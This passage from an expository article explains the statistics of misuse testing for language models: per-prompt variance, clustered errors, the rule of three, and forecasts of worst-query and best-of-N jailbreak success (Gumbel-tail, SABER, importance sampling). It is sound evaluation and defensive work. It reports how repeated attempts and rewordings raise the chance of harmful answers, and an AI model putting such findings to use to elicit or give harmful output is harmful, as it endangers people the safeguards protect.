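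Miller suggests adding answers per prompt only until *W*/*K* is much smaller than *B*. If the per-prompt probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from one answer to two removes a third of the variance, going to four removes half, and no number of answers removes more than two thirds. Repeated answers are also the only way to tell pattern A from pattern B and to estimate the error for a fixed list.

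Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness of the seeds in theory, bringing *W* down to zero. But it also changes the model's behaviour and can move the variance into *B*, which repeated answers cannot reduce. In one of Miller's examples, the between-prompt variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Miller advises against changing the temperature unless the tester wants to study the model at the new setting.

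*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models for cultural values rather than misuse, cites a calculation in which increasing the number of repeats from one to 20 raised a reliability score only from 0.347 to 0.365. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures the share of variation in results that reflects real differences.

The same limit applies to scaffolds. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed tests of agents' capabilities in which most models ran in only two or three scaffolds. Rankings of models paired with their scaffolds were very reliable, with scores of 0.935 to 0.994. Rankings of the models alone scored between 0.148 and 0.841, because some models did better in some scaffolds than in others. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the model-only scores by at most about 0.10. A misuse test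 of an agent in a single scaffold has the same weakness if the tester wants to describe the model's weights across scaffolds. Likewise, a test of one checkpoint covers only one training run, however many prompts it contains.

### The fixed list and the wider population

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) bases its methods on the distinction between benchmark accuracy (on a fixed list of questions) and generalized accuracy (on all similar questions). Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). These benchmarks measure ability, but the same formulas apply if we count harmful answers instead of correct ones.

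The usual method, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √*n*, gave valid error bars for generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond but much too wide ones for benchmark accuracy. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, points out that two models can differ significantly on the fixed benchmark even when the evidence is too weak to conclude that they differ on similar questions.

The same thing can easily happen with misuse. Suppose a developer retrains the pattern B model and the new version refuses one of the two weak prompts. On the fixed list, the rate has fallen from 2% to exactly 1%, with no sampling error. As an estimate for the population of prompts, the one-point improvement has a standard error of about one point, because only one prompt out of 100 changed. The developer has fixed that prompt but cannot yet conclude that the new version complies with fewer harmful requests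 in general.

That standard error would have been larger, about 1.7 points, if the developer had tested the two versions on separate lists of prompts. Using the same prompts cancels some of the between-prompt variance, because both versions get the same easy and hard requests. Miller recommends this kind of paired comparison whenever two models have answered the same questions, because it improves precision without extra testing.

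One reasonable objection to calculating errors for a population at all is that the formula assumes the tester drew the prompts at random, which misuse testers almost never do. They write prompts themselves, collect them from public lists or, like MLCommons, keep the ones that worked on other models. Miller's super-population is hypothetical, and its contents are hard to specify when nobody could draw another prompt from it. On this view, only the rate for the fixed list is well defined.

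But a developer that publishes a misuse rate expects readers to draw conclusions about requests outside the fixed list, so the standard error for new prompts is the smallest uncertainty they should assume. It shows how much the rate would vary if the same process, such as the same team of red-teamers with the same instructions, produced another list. It does not account for any differences between those prompts and what real users ask for.

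### The same mistake in psychology and ecology

Researchers in other fields found this problem decades before language models existed. If 50 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs and take slightly longer over the verbs, a psychologist who averages each person's times for each word type may find a highly significant difference. But a few unusual verbs might explain it. Testing another 500 people on the same words would make the result look even more certain without showing that it holds for other verbs.

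In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticized psychologists for treating the words in their experiments as fixed effects and then drawing conclusions about language in general. He called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". A fixed effect is a condition that the researcher cares about for its own sake, while a random effect is a sample from something larger. In a misuse test, the prompts correspond to the words in those experiments and the seeds to the participants.

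Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that tests that allowed for variation only among people, or only among words, could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases. The blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* credits a 1964 paper by Coleman with raising the problem, and extends it to faces, voices and logic puzzles. It also notes that ignoring the variation is not an error when the claim is only about a fixed list.

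Ecologists call a closely related mistake pseudoreplication. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, defined it as testing for the effect of a treatment when the researcher has not repeated the treatment, or when the repetitions are not independent. Hurlbert checked 176 studies and found it in 27% of them, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests. Hurlbert (1993), in *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine*, recalled naming three common forms, including "sacrificial" pseudoreplication. An ecologist commits this form by taking ten water samples from each of 100 ponds and analysing them as 1,000 independent samples. Similarly, calculating a pooled standard error for a misuse rate treats ten answers to each of 100 prompts as 1,000 independent answers.

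Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, lists pseudoreplication as a common failure in studies of language models. Lin advises researchers to decide on the unit of analysis before the experiment, and to report how many independent groups the data contain and how similar the observations within a group are.

That similarity determines how much the pooled method understates the error. If ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts, the correct variance for the population is the pooled variance multiplied by

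1 + (*K* − 1)ρ

Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. In pattern B, ρ is 1 and the factor is 10, so the correct standard error is about 3.2 (√10) times the pooled one. In the traffic example, ρ is about 0.2. With ten answers per prompt, the factor is 2.8, and 1,000 answers give about as much precision as 355 independent ones.

### Resampling prompts and answers

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. It is useful when a rate has no simple formula for its error, for example because it counts any success in 50 attempts. For a test with several answers per prompt, a common version works in two stages:

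1. Draw *n* prompts at random from the list, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each prompt drawn, draw *K* of its answers in the same way.
3. Calculate the misuse rate from the answers drawn.
4. Repeat the first three steps, say, 10,000 times.
5. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the 10,000 rates.

The spread of the 10,000 rates estimates the standard error. For a claim about the fixed list of prompts, the tester should skip the first step, keeping every prompt and redrawing only the answers. For a claim about the population of prompts, the tester must redraw the prompts too.

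The second step, redrawing each prompt's answers, is unnecessary when estimating the rate for the population and can make the standard error too large. A prompt's observed share already includes the random variation in its answers, so redrawing them counts that variation almost twice. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a library that avoids this by redrawing whole groups and keeping the observations in each group together. The next table gives the approximate standard error under each procedure, again for 100 prompts with 10 answers each.

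| What the tester redraws | Suitable claim | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 answers, ignoring prompts | Either, but only if all prompts are alike | 0.44 points | 0.44 points |
| Answers within each prompt | This list of prompts | 0.42 points | 0 |
| Prompts, with their answers intact | The population of prompts | 0.44 points | 1.4 points |
| Prompts, then answers within them | The population, but often too wide | 0.61 points | 1.4 points |

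The 0.42 in the second row is slightly too low because ten answers per prompt understate the spread. With 50, the error would almost disappear.

### Related prompts

Prompts are often related as well. A tester may write five versions of one request, or translate each request into several languages. If the model helps with one version, it probably helps with the others, so they are not independent draws from the population. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. To calculate a clustered standard error, subtract the overall rate from every score, add up the differences within each cluster to get a total *D*, and then combine the clusters:

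standard error = (1/*N*) × √(Σ *D*²)

where *N* is the total number of answers. Differences within a cluster cancel if they are unrelated and build up if they tend to go the same way.

We can check this on pattern B by treating the ten answers to each prompt as a cluster. The two weak prompts each have a total of 10 × 0.98 = 9.8, and the other 98 each have 10 × −0.02 = −0.2. The squares of these 100 totals add up to 196. The square root of 196 is 14, and dividing by the 1,000 answers gives 1.4 points, as before.

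Now suppose the 100 prompts are 20 requests in five wordings each, and the two weak prompts are wordings of the same request. That request has a total of 20 − 1 = 19, and each of the other 19 requests has a total of −1. The squares add up to 380, and the standard error rises to 1.9 points. The test now has only 20 independent units, and all the harmful answers come from one of them.

Miller measured the effect of clustering in real tests of Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44, a ratio of 3.05. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, a set of school math problems translated into several languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, so the size of the correction is hard to guess in advance. Anthropic's misuse test for Fable 5.1 covers seven languages. If its prompts are translations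 of one another, the ordinary standard error may be too small, as it was on MGSM.

When using the bootstrap, a tester who wants to know about new requests should redraw whole requests, with all their wordings and answers. A tester who only wants to know about new wordings of the same 20 requests should keep the requests and redraw the wordings within each. Neither method works well with few clusters. Didenko and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of about 50 clusters, and report that with 11 to 20, tests designed to give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time.

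### Small tests

Most published error bars rely on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For pattern B and the population of prompts, this interval is −0.7% to 4.7%. A misuse rate cannot be negative, and this one cannot be zero because the test found harmful answers.

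Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often such intervals contain the true value. They picked 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 tests for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 tests. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true rate less than 95% of the time.

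The problem is worse for misuse rates because they are close to zero. If the true rate is 2% and a tester collects one answer to each of 100 prompts, the usual 95% interval contains the true rate only about 87% of the time. It misses mostly when the test finds no harmful answers, because the interval then shrinks to a single point at zero. The bootstrap has the same weakness. When a tester redraws the prompts in pattern B, about 13% of the new lists contain neither weak prompt, so the interval starts at zero.

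Two alternatives stayed close to 95% in the simulations. One is Wilson's method. Hart and colleagues misapplied it to a single deal of cards, but it suits 100 independent results well. For two harmful prompts out of 100, it gives an interval of 0.6% to 7.0%. The other is a Bayesian method, which starts with a prior, a distribution of belief about the rate before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, the interval is again 0.6% to 7.0%. Both intervals rightly extend further above 2% than below it, because a test of 100 prompts can easily miss weak ones.

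These simulations favored the Bayesian method because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that it assumes. When they tried other distributions, its coverage was generally no lower than that of the usual intervals. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reached a similar conclusion from separate simulations that included real test results. Nearly all bootstrap methods were overconfident with fewer than 100 items, and Arawjo recommends Wilson's method for a single yes-or-no rate.

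Chandrahas notes that Wilson's method needs independent yes-or-no results. It works for pattern B because every prompt's share is either 0 or 1, and it works for any model if each prompt gets one answer. It does not directly apply when a prompt gets ten answers and its share is, for example, 30%. Arawjo's software includes intervals adapted for repeated runs, but Arawjo leaves validating them to later work. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions, even clustered standard errors failed in small tests, and only intervals from a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage.

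### Models with several levels

A model of this kind describes how the per-prompt probabilities vary instead of estimating each one separately. Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models, which in their simplest form assume that

log(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)) = *a* + *u*ᵢ

where *a* is the same for all prompts and *u*ᵢ, which follows a bell curve around zero, makes prompt *i* easier or harder. The logarithm keeps *p*ᵢ between 0 and 1. A wide spread of *u*ᵢ means that the model is closer to pattern B. *a* describes a typical prompt and not the misuse rate, which requires averaging *p*ᵢ over all prompts. In the traffic example, a typical harmful request has a 1% chance of success but the average is 3.9%.

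On GPQA-Diamond, mixed models gave about the same generalized accuracy as simple averages, with narrower error bars. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, which testers can partly check against the data. Mixed models also estimate how much of the variance is between questions and how much is within each question. Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading small tables about penguins and judging logical arguments, had the same average score of roughly 83%. But the language models' results were more consistent within each penguin question and varied more between questions than on the logic task. The penguin task was closer to pattern B and the logic task closer to pattern A. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses mixed models with a term for each prompt to analyse repeated runs of several tests, including the safety test SafetyBench.

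*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a Bayesian framework from the UK AI Security Institute, adds more levels. It groups repeated answers into items, items into subdomains such as one set of coding problems, and subdomains into domains such as coding. For misuse, the levels could be answers, prompts, types of request and policy areas. The framework is designed to give stable estimates even with fewer than 20 data points, which matters for agent tests because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars.

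Partial pooling lets results from one group inform the estimate for another. Suppose misuse rates average 2% across policy areas, and vary by an amount that gives this average the same weight as 100 answers, two of them harmful. If a new area yields two harmful answers out of 20, its raw rate is 10%, but the pooled estimate is (2 + 2)/(100 + 20), or 3.3%. With 200 harmful answers out of 2,000, the pooled estimate would be 9.6%, because the area's own data would outweigh the average from other areas.

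Partial pooling reduces the error on average, but it can hide the kind of failure that misuse testers look for. If the area with two harmful answers out of 20 really has a rate of 10%, the pooled estimate is about a third of the true rate. A bell curve of prompt difficulties also poorly describes a model that always fails on a few prompts and never on the rest. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) allows for up to four groups of items, each with its own spread of probabilities, which could describe such a model if the test contained enough of the prompts it fails on.

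More elaborate statistical models cannot make up for a short list of prompts. Tironi and colleagues applied theirs to 20 AI models on a mathematics test with 30 tasks and five attempts at each. Their intervals for three measures of repeated success were 25 to 30 points wide, mostly because there were only 30 tasks. All the intervals contained the values they had calculated from 80 attempts, but this is a weak check because those attempts were at the same 30 tasks, while the intervals also allow for results differing on other tasks.

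The choice of levels can change the quantity being estimated as well as the error bar. Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items, where it scored about 47%, and 6,768 reasoning items, where it scored about 84%. Averaging over all items gives 78%, because most of them are reasoning items. HiBayES gives an overall score about midway between the two domain scores. The simple average weights every item equally, while HiBayES weights the domains equally, so the two figures measure different quantities, although Luettgau and colleagues say that the simple average overestimates performance. In misuse tests too, testers should choose these weights deliberately rather than let the software set them.

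Bayesian methods also require a prior, and researchers disagree about how to choose it. Bowyer and colleagues prefer an even prior, so that the error bars depend only on the test results. Luettgau and colleagues argue that testers usually know something in advance and should state it openly so that others can criticise it. For misuse, an even prior assumes that a model is as likely to help with more than half of harmful requests as with fewer, which is hard to defend for a recent commercial model. It raises the average estimate from 2% to 2.9% when 2 of 100 results are harmful, but only to 2.1% when 20 of 1,000 are. The choice of prior therefore matters most in small tests, and testers can show its effect by repeating the analysis with another prior.

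### What the interval means for one checkpoint

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests. For a misuse rate, repeating the test means drawing new prompts, new seeds or both, while keeping the same checkpoint. The interval therefore makes sense even for a unique checkpoint, because only the prompts or seeds need to vary.

People often read the 95% confidence interval as having a 95% chance of containing the true rate. Bowyer and colleagues point out that this describes a Bayesian credible interval, which depends on a prior. The two intervals are nearly identical in pattern B, so the misreading does little harm there. It can do more harm when the test is small and the tester has strong reasons to expect a low rate.

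A worse mistake is to treat the interval as a range of risks for individual requests. In pattern B, the interval for the population is 0.6% to 7.0%, but every prompt on the list has a probability of either 0% or 100%, so none falls inside it. Testing 10,000 prompts would narrow the interval to roughly 1.7% to 2.3% without changing those probabilities.

The interval also takes the judge's labels as given. More prompts or seeds make it narrower but do not correct the judge's errors.

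## Rare misuse and very large numbers of requests

A service with millions of users may give harmful answers every day even if a test measured a misuse rate of zero, because a rate too low to show up in the test can add up to many cases. Which rates such a test can rule out depends on the number of prompts and how they relate to one another.

### What a test with no harmful answers shows

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 harmful prompts independently from a population, samples one answer to each, and finds nothing harmful. If the misuse rate is *r*, the chance of this result is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰⁰. At a rate of 0.01%, a clean test is quite likely, with a chance of 74%. At 1%, it is practically impossible. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean test of *n* prompts has a chance of only 5%:

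(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *r*) is almost exactly −*r*, so

*r* ≈ 3/*n*

If a test of 3,000 sampled prompts finds no misuse, the 95% upper confidence bound on the misuse rate is 0.1%. This bound comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of prompts and which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 99% confidence, the 3 is replaced by 4.6.

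Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases does not show that a drug is harmless, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. For a misuse test, the equivalent question is what share of harmful answers the judge catches, because the bound doubles if it catches only half.

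The bound is also not an estimate of the rate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators want drug companies to use 3/*n* when they classify how common such a side effect is, which can make the side effect look more common than it is. A model with a bound of 0.1% may have a true rate of 0.1%, 0.0001% or zero.

Now suppose the tester samples ten answers to each of 300 prompts. This again gives 3,000 answers, but they may not be independent evidence about new prompts. In pattern B, where a few prompts always get a harmful answer and the rest never do, the test has only 300 independent results, so the upper bound on the misuse rate is 3/300, or 1%. No other pattern gives a weaker bound, because for any given misuse rate, pattern B makes a test with no harmful answers most likely.

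The table shows the bounds for new prompts and how many harmful answers each allows, on average, per million harmful requests of the same kind.

| Test with no harmful answers | 95% upper bound | Most harmful answers expected in a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 prompts, one answer each | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300 prompts, ten answers each, if all prompts are equally risky | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| The same, if weak prompts succeed 30% of the time and others never | 0.3% | 3,100 |
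| The same, if weak prompts always succeed and others never | 1% | 10,000 |

When a test produces some harmful answers, the tester can see whether they cluster on a few prompts. When it produces none, the tester can't tell whether harmful answers would cluster, so the safe bound for new prompts is 1%. For the 300 tested prompts themselves, the bound is 0.1% whether or not they would cluster.

The last column covers only harmful requests. In the earlier example of a chat service, one message in a thousand was a harmful request, so a million messages would contain about 1,000 of them. A bound of 0.1% would mean at most about one harmful answer to those requests, and a bound of 1% would mean at most about ten.

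Multiplying a rate by the number of requests also multiplies any ambiguity in the rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* applies this calculation to a test of 90 prompts with 100 answers each. For the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, the result is 1,262 incidents per 100,000 requests if only harmful answers count, and 7,821 if gibberish and other failures to refuse count too.

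If harmful answers come in clusters, a given day is less likely to have any, even when the average number per day stays the same. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day and averages one harmful answer a day. If harmful answers occur independently, about 63% of days have at least one. If they come in bursts of 100, because someone who finds a request that works keeps repeating it, about 1% of days have any.

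### One program and many random demands

Engineers have long had to judge the reliability of software that, like a model checkpoint, is identical in every copy and doesn't wear out. An aircraft's control program is one example. Its inputs vary at random, so if it handles some of them wrongly, it fails at random times. It therefore has a probability of failure per input, although Butler and Finelli acknowledge in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that in one sense the reliability of such a program is meaningless, because the program is either correct or incorrect.

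This probability requires a population of inputs but not of programs, which partly addresses the worry about having only one model. In theory, a model at temperature zero is like a program that always responds to the same input in the same way, because in both cases only the choice of input is random.

Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, defined a system's operational profile as a numerical description of how people will use it. The request distribution plays the same role in a misuse test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, stress that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. The same operating system may fail much more often at one site than at another, so test cases have to be statistically representative of real use.

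Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what failure-free testing shows about the future. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, the chance that a program which has run for *t*₀ hours without failing will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run for some number of hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for that many more. Similarly, a model that gave no harmful answers in 3,000 test requests has a 50% chance of getting through the next 3,000 without one, but only a 0.3% chance of getting through the next million.

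Someone with good reasons to expect a low rate would be more optimistic, but most of their confidence would then come from those reasons, not the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand must essentially believe in the million hours before testing. Past successes with the same development method give limited support for such a belief. After *n* successes in *n* projects, an observer with no other knowledge should put the next project's chance of success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 90% after eight successes.

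### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

Aviation requirements are far stricter than anything testers ask of language models. Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. Observing a single failure would take about 1.1 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

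Chatbots are easier to test. Showing with 95% confidence that a misuse rate is below one in a million takes three million independent prompts with no harmful answers. If each answer takes ten seconds and a company runs 1,000 at a time, the test takes a little over eight hours. Butler and Finelli found that testing is feasible for a system that receives few inputs in operation and can process them quickly in a test. At one input a month in operation and a tenth of a second per input in a test, their million years of testing would take 16 days.

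It is then difficult to find three million independent, realistic prompts and to label the answers correctly. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that faster computers had made much longer tests possible, but that confidence now depended more on the software that runs the test and on the "oracle" that decides whether each output is correct. In a misuse test, the oracle is the judge. At a true rate of one in a million, even a very accurate judge can flag far more harmless answers than harmful ones.

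Fixing the failures that a test finds helps less and less over time. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military-style command and control system whose engineers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common faults show up early, and the ones that remain are rare. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which only more testing can rule out. Retraining a model after a failed test produces a new checkpoint, so clean answers from the old one cannot simply count towards *n* in the rule of three.

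Developers could try to reach a very low rate by combining safeguards. If a model complies with one harmful request in 1,000 and a separate filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000, multiplying the two gives one in a million. This is correct only if the filter also misses one in 1,000 of the harmful answers this model gives. Butler and Finelli examined the same assumption for aircraft systems that run several separately written programs and take a vote on their outputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, different versions failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, and an unusually worded request could likewise confuse both a model and its filter.

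Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software, but Ashmore argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that readers often thought they had proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had claimed only that each kind of evidence has a limit, which depends on the system and on how much testing is practical.

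### Forecasting the riskiest requests

The rule of three uses only the fact that no answer was harmful. Jones and colleagues get more information from each request by measuring its elicitation probability, their name for the per-prompt probability. Of two requests that both drew a refusal, one may have a probability of one in a hundred and the other one in a billion, and the difference matters when millions of similar requests arrive. Their method has four steps.

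1. Draw a sample of requests and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p* and spreads out very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to find the threshold *Q*(*n*), the probability that only one request in *n* exceeds.

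The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the type called Gumbel, for which the logarithm of the share above a given score falls in a straight line at the high end. This is the "Gumbel-tail" method. For the original probabilities, it implies that

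−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*⁻ᵈ

where the test data determine the positive constants *C* and *d*.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has a probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has gone from −4 to −3, which is a quarter closer to zero. The method therefore shrinks the logarithm by a quarter of its current size for each further tenfold increase in requests.

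| Number of requests *n* | Probability exceeded by one request in *n* | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues use these thresholds to forecast three measures of risk. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among *n* requests, which they forecast as *Q*(*n*). In the example, it is 2.1% for 100,000 requests. The behavior frequency is the share of requests whose probability exceeds a chosen level, so for a level of 2.1% it is one in 100,000. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of *n* requests gets a single answer:

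1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Researchers forecast the aggregate risk, which is the probability that at least one of many requests produces a harmful answer, by simulating the requests. They take most of the requests' probabilities from the test results and the highest ones from the fitted line. The aggregate risk can be high even if the worst-query risk, the highest probability for any single request, is low. For example, if 100,000 requests each have a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, at least one harmful answer is almost certain.

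### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For four older Anthropic models, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these tests, the "harmful answer" was one specific sentence.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual worst-query risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it used 900 requests to predict the risk for 90,000. The average error was a factor of nearly 50, compared with about 235 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a typical factor of more than 1,000. Many of the probabilities were so small that such an error would rarely matter, and the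 average difference between forecast and outcome was less than two percentage points.

Forecasts that are too low are the most worrying for safety. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases and the simpler method in 72%. Jones and colleagues assume an unbiased forecast would be too low 50% of the time. But even the exact value of *Q*(*n*), the level that one request in *n* exceeds on average, would be too low about 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of *n* requests exceeds it. The Gumbel-tail method, at 34%, therefore tends to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error.

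The forecasts of behavior frequency were off by an average factor of six or seven, compared with a factor of thousands for the simpler method. The forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 requests were off by a factor of about 19, compared with more than 300 for the simpler method.

A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of only about 1.5, while using the highest probability in the test as the forecast was off by a factor of about three. When no tested request had a probability above 50% but a later one did, their method predicted this 75% of the time. These forecasts covered at most 10,000 requests, and a popular chatbot would need a much longer extrapolation.

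Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold for far larger numbers, and note that extending it to billions of requests requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But as Butler and Finelli warned, a statistical model that fits at moderate failure rates may not fit at very low ones, and no feasible experiment can check. Suppose one request in 100,000 is of a kind that the AI model always helps with. A test of 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of containing none of them, in which case its ten highest scores provide no information about them. The forecast for a million requests might be 5.4%, as in the table, when the true worst-query risk is 100%.

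### Predicting the result of repeated attempts

Jones and colleagues forecast what happens as the number of requests grows. A persistent user who tries the same request many times poses a different problem. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* presents SABER, a method that uses results from a smaller number of attempts to predict what share of requests will succeed at least once when each is tried many times.

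SABER assumes that attempts at one request are independent, and that the probability of success varies across requests according to a beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with two parameters, α and β. It can describe requests that all have similar probabilities as well as a mixture of very weak and very strong ones. Under these assumptions, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded after *N* attempts falls roughly in proportion to *N*⁻ᵅ. If *S*(*n*) is the share that succeeded within the *n* attempts of the test, the prediction is

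*S*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *S*(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)ᵅ

For example, if 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts, 40% have not yet succeeded. With an α of 0.4, making ten times as many attempts multiplies that share by 10⁻⁰·⁴, or about 0.4, which leaves 16%. The predicted success rate within 1,000 attempts is therefore 84%.

The researchers tested 159 harmful requests with three automated attack methods, two models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler calculation, which treats each request's observed share of successes as its true probability, was off by 12.04 points because it predicts that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed. SABER still worked fairly well with only 40 requests, with an average error of 2.9 points.

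This is good evidence for a tenfold extrapolation when attacks usually succeed, but it is not evidence about rare misuse, because the true success rate after 1,000 attempts was between 72% and 100% in all 12 combinations. The beta distribution also implies that every request will eventually succeed. If an outside filter always blocks some requests, the prediction for a very large number of attempts will be too high.

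### Measuring a very small probability directly

Both forecasting methods start from estimates for individual requests, which take many samples when harmful answers are rare. If a request produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 500 answers has a 95% chance of containing none. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They sample from an altered copy of the model that complies more often, then correct for the alteration.

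Each answer gets a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. For *k* answers from the copy, the estimate is

*p*(*x*) ≈ (1/*k*) × Σ weight × *h*(*y*)

where *h*(*y*) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the copy gives a harmful answer half the time and the original once in 10,000 times. The harmful answers then have an average weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. A sample of 500 contains about 250 of them, and 250 × 0.0002/500 gives 0.0001, the correct probability.

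Unlike the other two methods, this one needs no assumption about how probabilities vary between requests. But the copy must be able to give every harmful answer that the original can. If the copy very rarely gives one kind of harmful answer, most samples will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low. The tester also needs the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use the method on most commercial models.

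Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on five small open-weight models, checking its estimates against plain samples of 10,000 answers per request. It matched the plain results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They left out requests for which the 10,000 plain answers contained nothing harmful, so the comparison does not cover the rarest cases. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which is too low for any practical amount of plain sampling to confirm.

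Errors by the judge can also have a large effect. In the example, the copy gives harmless answers half as often as the original, so those answers have an average weight of about 2. Wrongly flagging one adds 2/500, or 0.4 percentage points, to an estimate that should be 0.01%.

The method showed how much a request's wording matters. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, not meant to get around the models' refusals. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated probability was about one in eight million in the original wording and 28% in the riskiest rewording. An accurate estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to what happens when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

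They then used a random 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst-case risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was an easy test, because nearly every request had rewordings in both groups. It shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings of known requests, but it didn't test whether the method works for new requests.

### When future requests differ from the tested ones

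The rule of three, the software calculations and the forecasts for new requests all assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not study what happens when it fails. The SABER researchers warn that α and β describe a particular set of requests and may change if that set changes. The accuracy figures cannot show whether the predictions would hold for a different distribution, because in each case the test data and the data used to check the predictions came from the same source.

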